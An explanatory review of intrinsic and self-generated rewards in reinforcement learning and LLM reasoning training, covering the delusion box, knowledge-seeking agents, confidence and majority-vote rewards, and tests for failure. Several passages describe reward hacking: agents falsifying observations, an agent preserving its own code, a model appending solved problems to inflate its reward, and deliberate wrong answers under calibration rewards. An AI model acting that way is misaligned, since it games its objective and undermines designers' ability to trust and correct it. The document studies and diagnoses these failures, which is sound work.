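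An agent rewarded for accurate prediction can make any place look like a dark room where nothing happens, so it doesn't have to find one.

The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent depends instead on how many possible rules an observation lets it discard. In the lamp room, 256 rules are possible at first. Pressing a button eliminates the three quarters that predicted another colour, leaving 64. If the agent programs the box to show red, all 256 rules predict that it will see red, so it can't discard any of them. It learns at most that the box exists and obeys its program. To learn more, it has to let real observations through.

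Ring and Orseau make this argument for an agent that already knows the true world when it chooses its actions, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent won't use the box consistently. The argument also assumes unlimited computing power. A practical agent could program the box with a pseudorandom number generator that its own forward model can't predict. If it were rewarded for prediction error, it would then keep earning reward from its own program indefinitely.

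The argument doesn't involve any trained agents. The closest experimental evidence comes from Hou and colleagues' experiments, in which an action that produced noise distracted the agents. This action worked like a delusion box that could only produce noise, although the researchers, rather than the agents, had built it.

Ring and Orseau then let the world read and overwrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent that can already show itself the highest reward can only do worse by losing that ability. In the simple case they analyse, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. The prediction-seeking agent must choose between falsified observations, which blind it to threats, and real ones, which cause prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects itself, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal.

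They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This goes far beyond their argument, because an agent that does not tamper with its sensors may still take apart anything it finds informative, including things that people value.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes a remedy for agents whose goal is something other than knowledge. The designer defines that goal in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. The agent would then gain nothing by showing itself a full battery if the battery was empty in its model. This requires an accurate model, but the paper argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler and more serious ways anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

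### Knowledge-seeking in a random world

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* introduced an agent that needs no teacher or outside reward and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. The agent measures its knowledge by how improbable its history has become. This works in a deterministic world, where an improbable observation rules out many possible worlds, but like surprisal, it fails in a random world because noise is improbable too. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau admitted that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and said that this could be considered self-delusion.

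In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replaced the measure with information gain. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls the old agent entropy-seeking and the new one information-seeking. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two coincide in deterministic worlds, because all uncertainty there is epistemic.

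Orseau and colleagues show that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information, learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, which would end its learning. This protection is limited because the agent also has to learn which actions lead to traps.

Suppose the lamp room contains a lever that, as far as the agent knows, has an even chance of destroying it. Finding out by pulling the lever is worth 1 bit. At $\gamma = 0.99$, pulling it first is worth $1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.99 \times 7.9 \approx 4.9$ bits, while pressing the four buttons first and then pulling it is worth 8.8 bits. The agent therefore leaves the lever until last, then pulls it because it has nothing else to learn. It would not pull the lever only if it were already certain of the result.

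### Exploration and irreversible traps

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents that explore to earn reward and are asymptotically optimal. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world, its expected return approaches the best return available from its current position. An agent in an inescapable trap meets this standard because no policy would do better there.

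The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent stops trying some course of action in a situation that keeps recurring.
2. Some computable world has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but would give the highest reward forever if the agent tried that course once more.
3. An asymptotically optimal agent must do well in that world too, so it can't stop. It has to try every computable course of action, for any finite number of steps, again and again.
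4. If one of these has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving $n$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is 37% after 1,000 tries and 0.005% after 10,000.

The agent therefore destroys itself with probability 1, unless it eventually stops having opportunities to do so, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacity. They point out that a person can do fatal harm with just a pen, so an advanced agent in the real world that had no means of destroying itself would have lost most of its ability to act. This reasoning doesn't extend to a chess program, which can't destroy itself but isn't incapacitated.

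The theorem assumes that no agent in the real world can get close to the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found a way to do so could stop exploring. It also requires the agent to do well in every computable world, including those whose laws change tomorrow. The theorem covers BayesExp and Inq, two agents that explore according to information gain. It doesn't apply to an agent trained with PPO and RND, which isn't guaranteed to do well in every computable world. It also gives no time by which any agent will be destroyed.

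In the comments on a post about *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one reader objected that we don't need to explore so exhaustively because we know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. The reply was that we are only fairly sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between missing out on knowledge and risking destruction. The objection is partly right, because an agent with good prior knowledge can give up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality and explore less, though it may then miss something valuable.

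Another reader asked why designers shouldn't aim for Bayes-optimality, which means maximizing expected reward given the agent's beliefs. Such an agent may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of ½, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If a try at step 100 fails, another try has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying it. The post's author replied that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is optimal for some prior. A Bayes-optimal agent can therefore be cautious, but isn't guaranteed to be.

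Cohen and colleagues propose that a trusted mentor should do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its reliance on the mentor falls to zero.

They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The comparison favours Mentee, because the mentor knew where every trap was and the other agents had no help. Mentee can still fall into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

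### Compared with hacking a task reward

Agents hack task rewards in similar ways. Ring and Orseau describe a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles that soon learns to do both by driving in circles. Its designer can see that the robot never gets anywhere. It is harder to notice when an agent hacks an intrinsic reward, because the designer has no finished task to check. The agent touring the ring receives a high novelty bonus at every step, as an agent exploring new territory would.

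A task reward also gives the agent fewer ways to cheat than an intrinsic reward does. Forgetting a room can change a novelty bonus, which depends on the agent's memory, but not a game's score. An agent can exploit its own learning mainly when the reward is intrinsic, although this may also be possible when a task reward comes from a trained network. An agent could exploit either kind of reward by falsifying its observations, if the task reward reaches it through its sensors.

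An intrinsic reward is sometimes harder to exploit than a task reward. The circling robot gets the same task reward on every lap, but a bonus based on lifetime visit counts would shrink as it repeated the loop, giving it an incentive to leave.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, warn that a reward can lead to very bad outcomes even if it only rarely differs from what the designers want. An intrinsic reward differs from what they want most of the time, so whether it is safe to add as a bonus depends on how much of it the agent can collect. A bonus given only once for each room in the ring can delay a task by at most 21 steps, while one that recovers after being collected can delay it indefinitely.

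## Language models trained on self-generated rewards

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, and they face the same choice of reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a set-up in which the model is the agent and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The current state and the new token determine the next state, so the only randomness comes from the model's sampling.

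A language model trained with reinforcement learning usually receives its reward after it finishes a response. A checker compares the final answer with a known correct one, or runs the model's program against tests. Someone has to supply the answers or tests for this sparse task reward, while a reward computed from the model's own outputs requires only questions.

Most of the experiments below use a learning algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and gives answer $i$ the advantage

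$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

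### Confidence and curiosity

Self-generated rewards for language models come in two sorts that push in opposite directions. Let $\pi(o_t)$ be the probability the model gave to the $t$th token of an answer $o$ with $T$ tokens, given everything before it. The average log-probability is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t)$$

A typical confidence reward is the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer, and a typical curiosity bonus is the same number with its sign reversed. If the model gave every token in one answer a probability of 0.9, the average is −0.105. If it gave every token in another answer a probability of 0.5, the average is −0.693. The confidence reward favours the first answer, and the curiosity bonus favours the second.

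Rewarding a language model for confidence resembles surprise minimization, except that the model minimizes surprise at its own words rather than at the world. Rewarding agreement between several sampled answers also favors answers the model already finds likely. These rewards usually replace the checker that grades answers, whereas curiosity bonuses are normally added to the checker's reward, because a model rewarded only for improbable text could score highly by writing gibberish.

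### Intuitor and self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which keeps GRPO and replaces the checker's verdict with a score called self-certainty. At each position in the answer, the score measures how far the model's prediction for the next token is from treating all tokens as equally likely:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j \in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(j)\big)$$

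Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $|V|$ its size, and $p_t(j)$ the probability of token $j$ at position $t$. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, while 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 score 1.27. A model that gives two tokens equal probability can therefore score well if it gives the others almost none.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems. Each update used 128 problems with seven answers each, plus a small penalty for moving away from the original model. One comparison model trained with the same settings on verified answers, and another on agreement with the most common answer. These are the percentages correct for the model with 3 billion parameters:

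| Reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (reasoning about code) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Verified answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Zhao and colleagues say that Intuitor matches training on verified answers in mathematics, but here it is two to three points behind. Its lead in writing code is larger, but depends on the training setup and the model's size. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, Intuitor scored 8.1% on LiveCodeBench, below the untrained model. The lead also disappeared in larger models, where Intuitor scored 19.0% against 20.0% for training on verified answers with 7 billion parameters, and 30.0% against 29.6% with 14 billion.

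When the researchers used a frozen copy of the original model to score confidence in each answer, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem. This raised its reward while its accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model avoided this exploit. But with the original settings, the 7-billion-parameter model also drifted into solving unrelated problems, and the researchers had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more answers.

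Self-certainty may work better as preparation for a task reward than as a bonus. Averaging the advantages from self-certainty and verified answers gave 63.2% on MATH500, slightly below verified answers alone. Training for one pass through the problems with self-certainty and then one with verified answers gave 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes with verified answers.

### When the majority is wrong

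A majority-vote reward gives 1 to every answer that matches the most common one, even if that answer has less than half the votes. Suppose 45% of a model's answers to a question agree on one wrong answer, 40% are right, and the other 15% are scattered. With many samples, GRPO assigns an advantage of +1.11 to the most common wrong answer and −0.90 to the right one. If a checker rewarded only correct answers, the advantages would be −0.82 for the wrong answer and +1.22 for the right one.

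He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. Let $p$ be the share of the most common answer and $w$ the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training ran until it had found the best model for that reward and penalty, the share would become

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/w}}{p\,e^{1/w} + (1-p)}$$

The next round starts from the new model. With $w = 1$, the question develops as follows:

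| Rounds | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| 1 | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| 2 | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| 3 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

The theorem is that the initial majority answer's share converges to 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. He and colleagues call this sharpening and extend the analysis to rewards for confidence. The theorem assumes that the most common answer never changes and that its share rises at every step. The first assumption needs many samples. With only eight, the right answer to our question wins the vote about 44% of the time, so early luck can push training towards it. The second doesn't guarantee convergence to 1, because the share could keep rising but level off below 1. The convergence rate stated in the proof also fits complete rounds like those in the table better than the single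 small updates of real training.

If the theorem holds on every question, the trained model's accuracy equals the share of questions on which its majority answer was correct before training. A builder could get the same accuracy without training by sampling many answers to each question and choosing the most common one. Training removes the need for this repeated sampling each time someone uses the model.

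### Rise and collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, a majority-vote reward worked at least as well as one based on verified answers on three competition benchmarks, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers tuned four settings for each of five self-generated rewards, and almost every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

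The failures differed by reward:

| Reward | Typical failure |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | Repetition |
| Low entropy at each token | Repetition |

A language model rewarded for its own confidence can raise its reward by changing the length of its answers. If the reward is the probability of the whole answer, shorter answers tend to score higher. When every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer has 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but rewards padding with predictable tokens. If 50 tokens have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 150 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the average to 0.13.

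Zhao and colleagues saw the same failures with the probability and entropy rewards, but they report that Intuitor stayed stable for two passes through their data, each about 59 updates. The batches differed, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but the run was short enough that Intuitor might still have declined later.

To see whether training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding average log-probability. Training didn't change whether the model's top answer was right in 22 cases. It changed the top answer from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. After training on six other problems, where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong, the model still solved two new problems it hadn't been trained on in that run. This is weak evidence of general improvement, because training had already corrected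 the same two problems in the first experiment.

### Why small datasets can be safe

He and colleagues also trained the model with majority voting on between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each time. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. Three repetitions with 32 problems and three with 512 gave the same results. Training on the 40 problems of the test benchmark didn't cause collapse either, and it improved the model's scores on both that benchmark and another.

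This can work even when the initial majority answer is wrong. In one test, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong. The model became more confident in its wrong answers, yet its scores on two other benchmarks rose. The researchers suggest that a small dataset changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original as the one trained on 32. These limits come from one small model and one source of problems, so 128 problems isn't a general safety threshold.

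Sharpening each question separately can't explain the collapse, since it would leave accuracy at the level of the initial vote. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the questions interfere through parameters they share. In a simplified model, every question has two possible answers and votes use three samples. If one answer has probability $p$, the average push on its log-odds is

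$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

so each question moves towards its current favourite. A shared parameter, such as a general preference for one answer, also moves all the questions together with strength $\lambda$. At first, questions with different favourites push it in opposite directions, but sampling noise upsets the balance. The imbalance grows while most questions are undecided, with $p$ between 0.21 and 0.79.

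With $N$ questions, each question's own parameter gets only $1/N$ of the training, while the shared one gets all of it. A larger dataset therefore keeps questions undecided for longer and gives the imbalance more time to grow. Above a critical size, every question ends up with the same answer:

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(0.096/F)}$$

Here 0.096 is the largest possible $F$, and 2.6 comes from simulations. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and favourites that start at 62%, the formula gives about 500 questions, close to the 536 in a simulation. The similarity to the 512 problems above is a coincidence, because nobody has measured $\lambda$ in that language model.

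Ding also trained a small neural network to compare sums of digits. The network never collapsed when its design removed the shared direction, and nearly always collapsed when he restored a strong one. This supports the mechanism, but measurements taken before training predicted the outcome in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Rewarding the network for balancing its two answers across questions stopped it from always giving the same one, but its accuracy still fell to chance.

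### The collapse step as a predictor

He et al. use the timing of this collapse to predict how much a model will gain from training on verified answers. They train the model on rewards from majority voting and record the step at which the share of those rewards that match the true ones falls below 1%. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more. The collapse step predicted the gain better than comparing a model's performance at one attempt per question and at 256. Testing all seven models this way took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

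The researchers' claim that the method needs no correct answers holds for training, but not for measuring reward accuracy as they define it. The evidence is also thin. In the fast version of the test, three models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so the correlation may depend largely on the gap between those groups. The method looks useful for rejecting poor candidates, but less so for choosing between good ones.

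### Paying for unusual answers

A model trained on verified answers can settle on one way of solving problems too early. In *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried a count bonus. They converted each solution to a short code and counted how often each code occurred, but most solutions got the same or similar codes, so the counts were a poor measure of novelty.

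They then used a bonus based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds its own text. With $B$ as the average log-probability with its sign reversed, the reward is

$$\tilde r = r + \omega \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

where $r$ is the checker's reward, $\alpha$ scales the bonus and $\kappa$ sets its cap. The weight $\omega$ plays the part of $\beta$ in the usual sum. For illustration, take $\omega = \alpha = 1$ and $\kappa = 2$, with $r = 1$ for a right answer and $-1$ for a wrong one.

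| Probability of each token | $B$ | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.11 | −0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.36 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.69, capped at 0.5 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

The reward is highest for unusual right answers and lowest for confident wrong ones. The cap on the bonus prevents even a very unusual wrong answer from scoring higher than a right one. If wrong answers scored 0 instead of −1, their cap would also be 0. They would then get no bonus, so the method couldn't penalize confident errors more heavily than unusual ones.

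Dai and colleagues tested the bonus on Qwen3-4B-Base. These are percentages of right answers:

| Training | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified answers | 87.3 | 63.6 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 48.2 |
| Verified answers plus bonus | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 50.6 |

The average gain disappeared when $\omega$ stayed constant. Lowering it gradually gave 48.7 or 49.7, depending on the schedule, and keeping it high before dropping it abruptly gave the full 50.6. The share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. Because each AIME set has only 30 problems, that rise amounts to about two more problems solved, so the gains are promising but small.

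The researchers also tried a bonus for disagreement between several value estimates. With PPO, using 16 estimates raised the average from 46.5 to 48.6, while using two made almost no difference.

Their most useful finding for anyone considering a confidence reward is that the perplexity bonus preserved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. In ordinary training on verified answers, without the bonus, the model was at first more confident when it was right, but this difference gradually vanished. A confidence reward depends on this difference, because it can't favour right answers if the model is equally sure of wrong ones.

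Some developers instead ask a model to state its confidence and reward it for both accuracy and calibration. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that this can encourage deliberate mistakes. Suppose a model that states confidence $c$ receives $1 - k(1-c)^2$ if right and $-kc^2$ if wrong. If its probability of being right is $p$, it does best to state $c = p$, and its expected reward is then $p - kp(1-p)$. With $k = 2$ and $p = 0.3$, the expected reward is −0.12, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with almost no stated confidence receives about 0. With $k = 1$, the expected reward is $p^2$, so trying to be right is always better. Tan and colleagues also observed this form of reward hacking on practical datasets.

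### The dispute over baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that many reported gains may come from underestimating the original models. They examined seven widely shared papers, three of them on confidence rewards, and found that most gave starting scores much lower than those from the models' developers or standardized evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original did when properly tested. Better prompts, sampling settings or methods of extracting the answer might have produced the same gains without training.

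A commenter on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, a forum version of the criticism, questioned one of the comparisons. A paper had reported a score of 49% for a Qwen model, the critics put the score at 64.3%, and the model's developers had reported 55.4%. The critics replied that the developers' figure was for the full MATH benchmark, not the 500-problem version, on which two other papers had found about 64%.

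The commenter's other, stronger point was that a better test might raise the scores before and after training equally, leaving the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should retest both models, but said that as far as they knew, the trained ones weren't publicly available. The commenter concluded that the papers had given too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false.

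Intuitor's results show signs of the same problem. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.3% on GSM8K, below the 3-billion-parameter model's 67.3%. The smallest model rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, and Zhao and colleagues say it initially struggled with chat-style prompts. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from learning to answer in the expected format. This affects the gains over the original models more than the comparison with training on verified answers, because both methods started from the same model and used the same tests.

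Contaminated data are a separate concern, because almost any reward might help a model recall answers to test problems it saw before reinforcement learning. One of the disputed papers reported that random rewards raised a Qwen model's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems and found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random or incorrect rewards gave small, unstable gains at best.

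The learning algorithm can also cause some sharpening, even when the reward favours neither answer. When Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on a choice between two equally good actions, the model drifted towards whichever one it had initially been more likely to choose.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments address part of the objection. Random rewards severely harmed their 3-billion-parameter model, so the benefit of self-certainty came from more than continued training. They also tested OLMo-2, whose training data are public. Self-certainty raised its MATH score from 30.2% to 37.2%, almost the same as the 37.4% from verified answers. Public data allow researchers to check for contamination but don't rule it out. OLMo-2 gained half a point on one of the two code benchmarks and lost about two points on the other.

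*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links such conflicting results to how well a model already suits the task. If this is right, a self-generated reward that works for one model may fail for another, even on the same questions.

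## Checking an intrinsically motivated agent

In the language-model experiments, the self-generated reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so any agent with an intrinsic reward needs checks beyond the reward itself. A builder can catch most failures with a fixed series of tests, starting with the training logs.

### Logging the two rewards

The log should record the task return, the intrinsic return and the length of every episode. If only the total is logged and it rises from 20 to 35, the task return may have risen from 5 to 20, or the intrinsic return from 15 to 30. The log should use the task score before any clipping. It should also include the bonus both before and after normalization, because normalization can keep the bonus steady while its raw value fades.

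The warning sign is an intrinsic return that stays high or rises for a long time while the task score stays flat. The log doesn't show why this happens, and a falling bonus doesn't prove that the agent is working well either. When Hou and colleagues ran LPM on *Montezuma's Revenge*, its reward gradually decayed, then spiked after about 20 million steps as the agent entered a new region, which anyone who stopped the run while the reward was low would have missed.

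It also helps to save and inspect the observations that earned the most intrinsic reward. In Burda and colleagues' recording of one episode, RND's bonus spiked highest when the agent first handled a torch. If the top hundred observations all show the same flickering lamp, the flicker is probably the source of the problem.

### Three control agents

The controls are an agent with no intrinsic bonus, one with only the bonus, and one with a random bonus of the same size. All three should use the same learner, training time and tuning effort as the agent under test.

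Training an agent without an intrinsic bonus shows what the learner can do alone. Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) used *RLeXplore*, a shared library of intrinsic rewards, to test agents on finding the goal of a maze. When the maze was the same in every episode, the agent without a bonus scored zero. When each episode used one of 200 mazes, it reached the goal half the time because some goals were close to the start. The bonuses added little in that setting.

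Training an agent on the bonus alone shows what behavior the bonus encourages when no task reward competes with it. If the agent never comes near anything the task requires, the bonus is unlikely to help. A good task score is harder to interpret, because exploring earns points in many games.

A reward can also change behaviour just by being positive or by varying. To control for this, the builder can record the bonuses from a real run and replay them step by step to another agent, whatever that agent does. If the second agent performs as well as the first, novelty or surprise did not cause the improvement. In Pathak and colleagues' version of this check, agents given random rewards never found the vest.

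Some random-looking substitutes for the bonus still reward novelty. Shuffling an agent's own bonuses within an episode leaves the episode's total unchanged, so the agent still earns more in episodes with more novelty. The error of a network trained to output zero for every image is no better as a sham bonus. Burda and colleagues point out that even this trivial prediction problem can drive exploration, because prediction errors tend to shrink with experience.

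*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports several such comparisons for its language-model agent, EMPO², on a simulated paint-mixing task. Without its intrinsic reward, the agent levelled off at a lower score. Halving the intrinsic reward, doubling it or replacing it with RND's mainly affected how fast and how steadily the agent learned. The agent evidently benefited from an intrinsic reward, but the experiment had no random-reward control, so it can't show that the reward had to track novelty.

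### Planting noise

The next test adds a source of randomness that is useless for the task and measures the share of steps the agent spends on it. A flickering wall and an action that produces random pictures expose different weaknesses, so both are worth trying.

The share of time an agent spends near noise means little without a baseline. In the grid world of Bhaskara and Wang, where half the cells are noisy, an agent moving at random spent 57% of its last 5,000 steps in the noisy cells. An agent rewarded by RND on its position spent 47% there, and one rewarded for prediction error was spending nearly all its time there within a few thousand steps. Another baseline is a copy of the environment in which the same screen shows a still picture. If the agent spends 30% of its time at the flickering screen and 5% at the still one, the noise probably accounts for the difference. A high, steady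 share suggests that the agent is trapped, but if the share keeps falling, the agent may just be slow to lose interest.

An agent that passes this test may still get stuck elsewhere. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents got stuck at a room boundary that was an ordinary part of the game. An agent can also get stuck on a process that is predictable in principle but too hard for its model to learn.

### Scoring old observations again

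To detect forgetting, the builder saves a few thousand observations from different stages of training, along with the bonus each one earned at the time. The builder then runs the current predictor on the saved set at regular intervals, without training on it, and recomputes the bonuses. The bonus for familiar places should fall and stay low. A rise while the agent is elsewhere indicates forgetting. The test applies only to lifelong bonuses, since episodic ones reset by design.

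RND normalizes its inputs with running statistics, which shift as the agent encounters new scenery. An old image's score can therefore change even if the predictor's weights haven't. The builder can check for this by scoring the old images twice, once with the current statistics and once with the original ones. If the scores rise only with the current statistics, normalization is probably the cause.

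Bhaskara and Wang come close to this test. Every 100 steps, they checked the world model on all 450 learnable cells, wherever the agent was. Under the prediction-error reward, the final error was 7.11. Guessing ½ for each of a cell's 200 black or white pixels would give an error of $\sqrt{200} \times \tfrac12 \approx 7.07$, so the model was no better than this guess. The final error can't show whether the model forgot those cells or never learned them. A builder can find out which happened by plotting the error over time for cells the agent has visited.

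Forgetting may be harmless if the agent never exploits it, so the builder should compare any rise in the bonus with the agent's return visits.

### Removing the bonus

Switching off the bonus during evaluation doesn't remove its influence, because the policy has already learned from it. The builder should first measure the unchanged policy's task score, then continue training with $\beta = 0$ and measure it again. The comparison agent should get the same total amount of training, all of it on the task reward.

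If the score rises after the bonus is removed, the bonus was probably lowering it. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus can bias the trained policy in this way. In the pole-balancing experiments of *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019), agents with an added bonus tended to oscillate around the best return, while agents with separate task and exploration policies settled. If the score collapses, as it did under PIES, the agent still needed the bonus to reach its rewards.

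*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for agents pretrained without a task reward, completely separates intrinsic rewards from task rewards. Agents train for up to 2 million steps on an intrinsic reward alone, then for 100,000 steps on the task reward alone. In 9 of 18 experiments, longer intrinsic training either didn't improve later task performance or made it worse. When agents observed exact coordinates instead of images, those that started from random weights were competitive with those pretrained on most of the intrinsic rewards.

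The second phase is deliberately short, so it measures how quickly an agent adapts and not how good it would eventually become.

### Measuring coverage and prediction

An agent can earn a high intrinsic return without having seen or learned much, so the last test measures both directly. Coverage is the number of distinct situations the agent reaches in a fixed number of steps. The builder should define those situations without reference to the bonus. Held-out prediction error is a forward model's error on transitions it never trained on, such as recordings of a person driving the robot. If an agent has no forward model, the builder can train one on the agent's experience, using the same architecture for every agent in the comparison.

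An agent can explore broadly and still predict poorly. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the count bonus spread visits broadly but left a larger error on the learnable cells than random movement did, 5.59 against 2.35. Noisy transitions need a separate score because including them in the average can make this difference look smaller. If the test set also contained an equal number of noisy cells, each with an unavoidable error of about 7.07, the average error would be 6.33 for the count bonus and 4.71 for random movement.

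Even good results on both measures leave open whether the agent has learned anything the task needs.

### How many runs

Burda and colleagues offer two explanations for why ten new runs of RND's best setting scored so differently from their earlier five. Scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* probably depend heavily on discrete choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room, which produce many outliers. The earlier runs also used an older version of the code, and subtle differences may have contributed, so a builder should record the code version as carefully as the seeds.

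The number of runs affects how reliable an average score is. Suppose half of all runs score 10,000 and the other half 2,500, so the true mean is 6,250. The average of five runs is wrong by at least 2,250 points 37.5% of the time, and the average of ten runs is wrong by that much about 11% of the time.

A common rule for comparing two agents is

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

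where $n$ is the number of runs per agent, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the true difference in mean score. This many runs give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. In the example, $\sigma$ is 3,750, so a difference of 5,000 needs 9 runs per agent and a difference of 2,000 needs 56. A few pilot runs can supply a rough value for $\sigma$. The builder should then fix $n$ in advance, since adding runs until the result looks significant produces false positives.

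Yuan and colleagues use ten seeds for their main comparisons and report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. This measure limits the effect of outliers but can hide rare successes. If two runs in ten solve the task and the other eight score zero, the interquartile mean is zero, so a plot should show every run.

### Benchmarks and shared code

Shared code makes comparisons fairer, because small implementation choices can matter as much as the reward. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, RND scored zero in *Super Mario Bros.* when its inputs weren't normalized using running statistics. On a small key-and-door task in MiniGrid, their version of RND succeeded in 82% of episodes, compared with 0% in earlier work. On a larger version of the task, their version of RIDE, which rewards actions that change the agent's encoding of the scene, succeeded in only 12% of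 episodes, compared with 25% in earlier work.

| Resource | What it offers | What it leaves untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| URLB | Twelve tasks for a simulated walker, four-legged robot and arm, and eight intrinsic rewards with a common learner | Bonuses added to a task reward, the variety of data collected, and scenes as complex as those real robots face |
| RLeXplore | Eight intrinsic rewards that work with different learners | Skill discovery, and some powerful methods without public code |
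| MiniGrid | Small grid worlds in which a builder can count visits exactly | Camera images and continuous movement |
| Crafter | An open world with a list of achievements | Whether curiosity helps in a world that nobody designed as a game |

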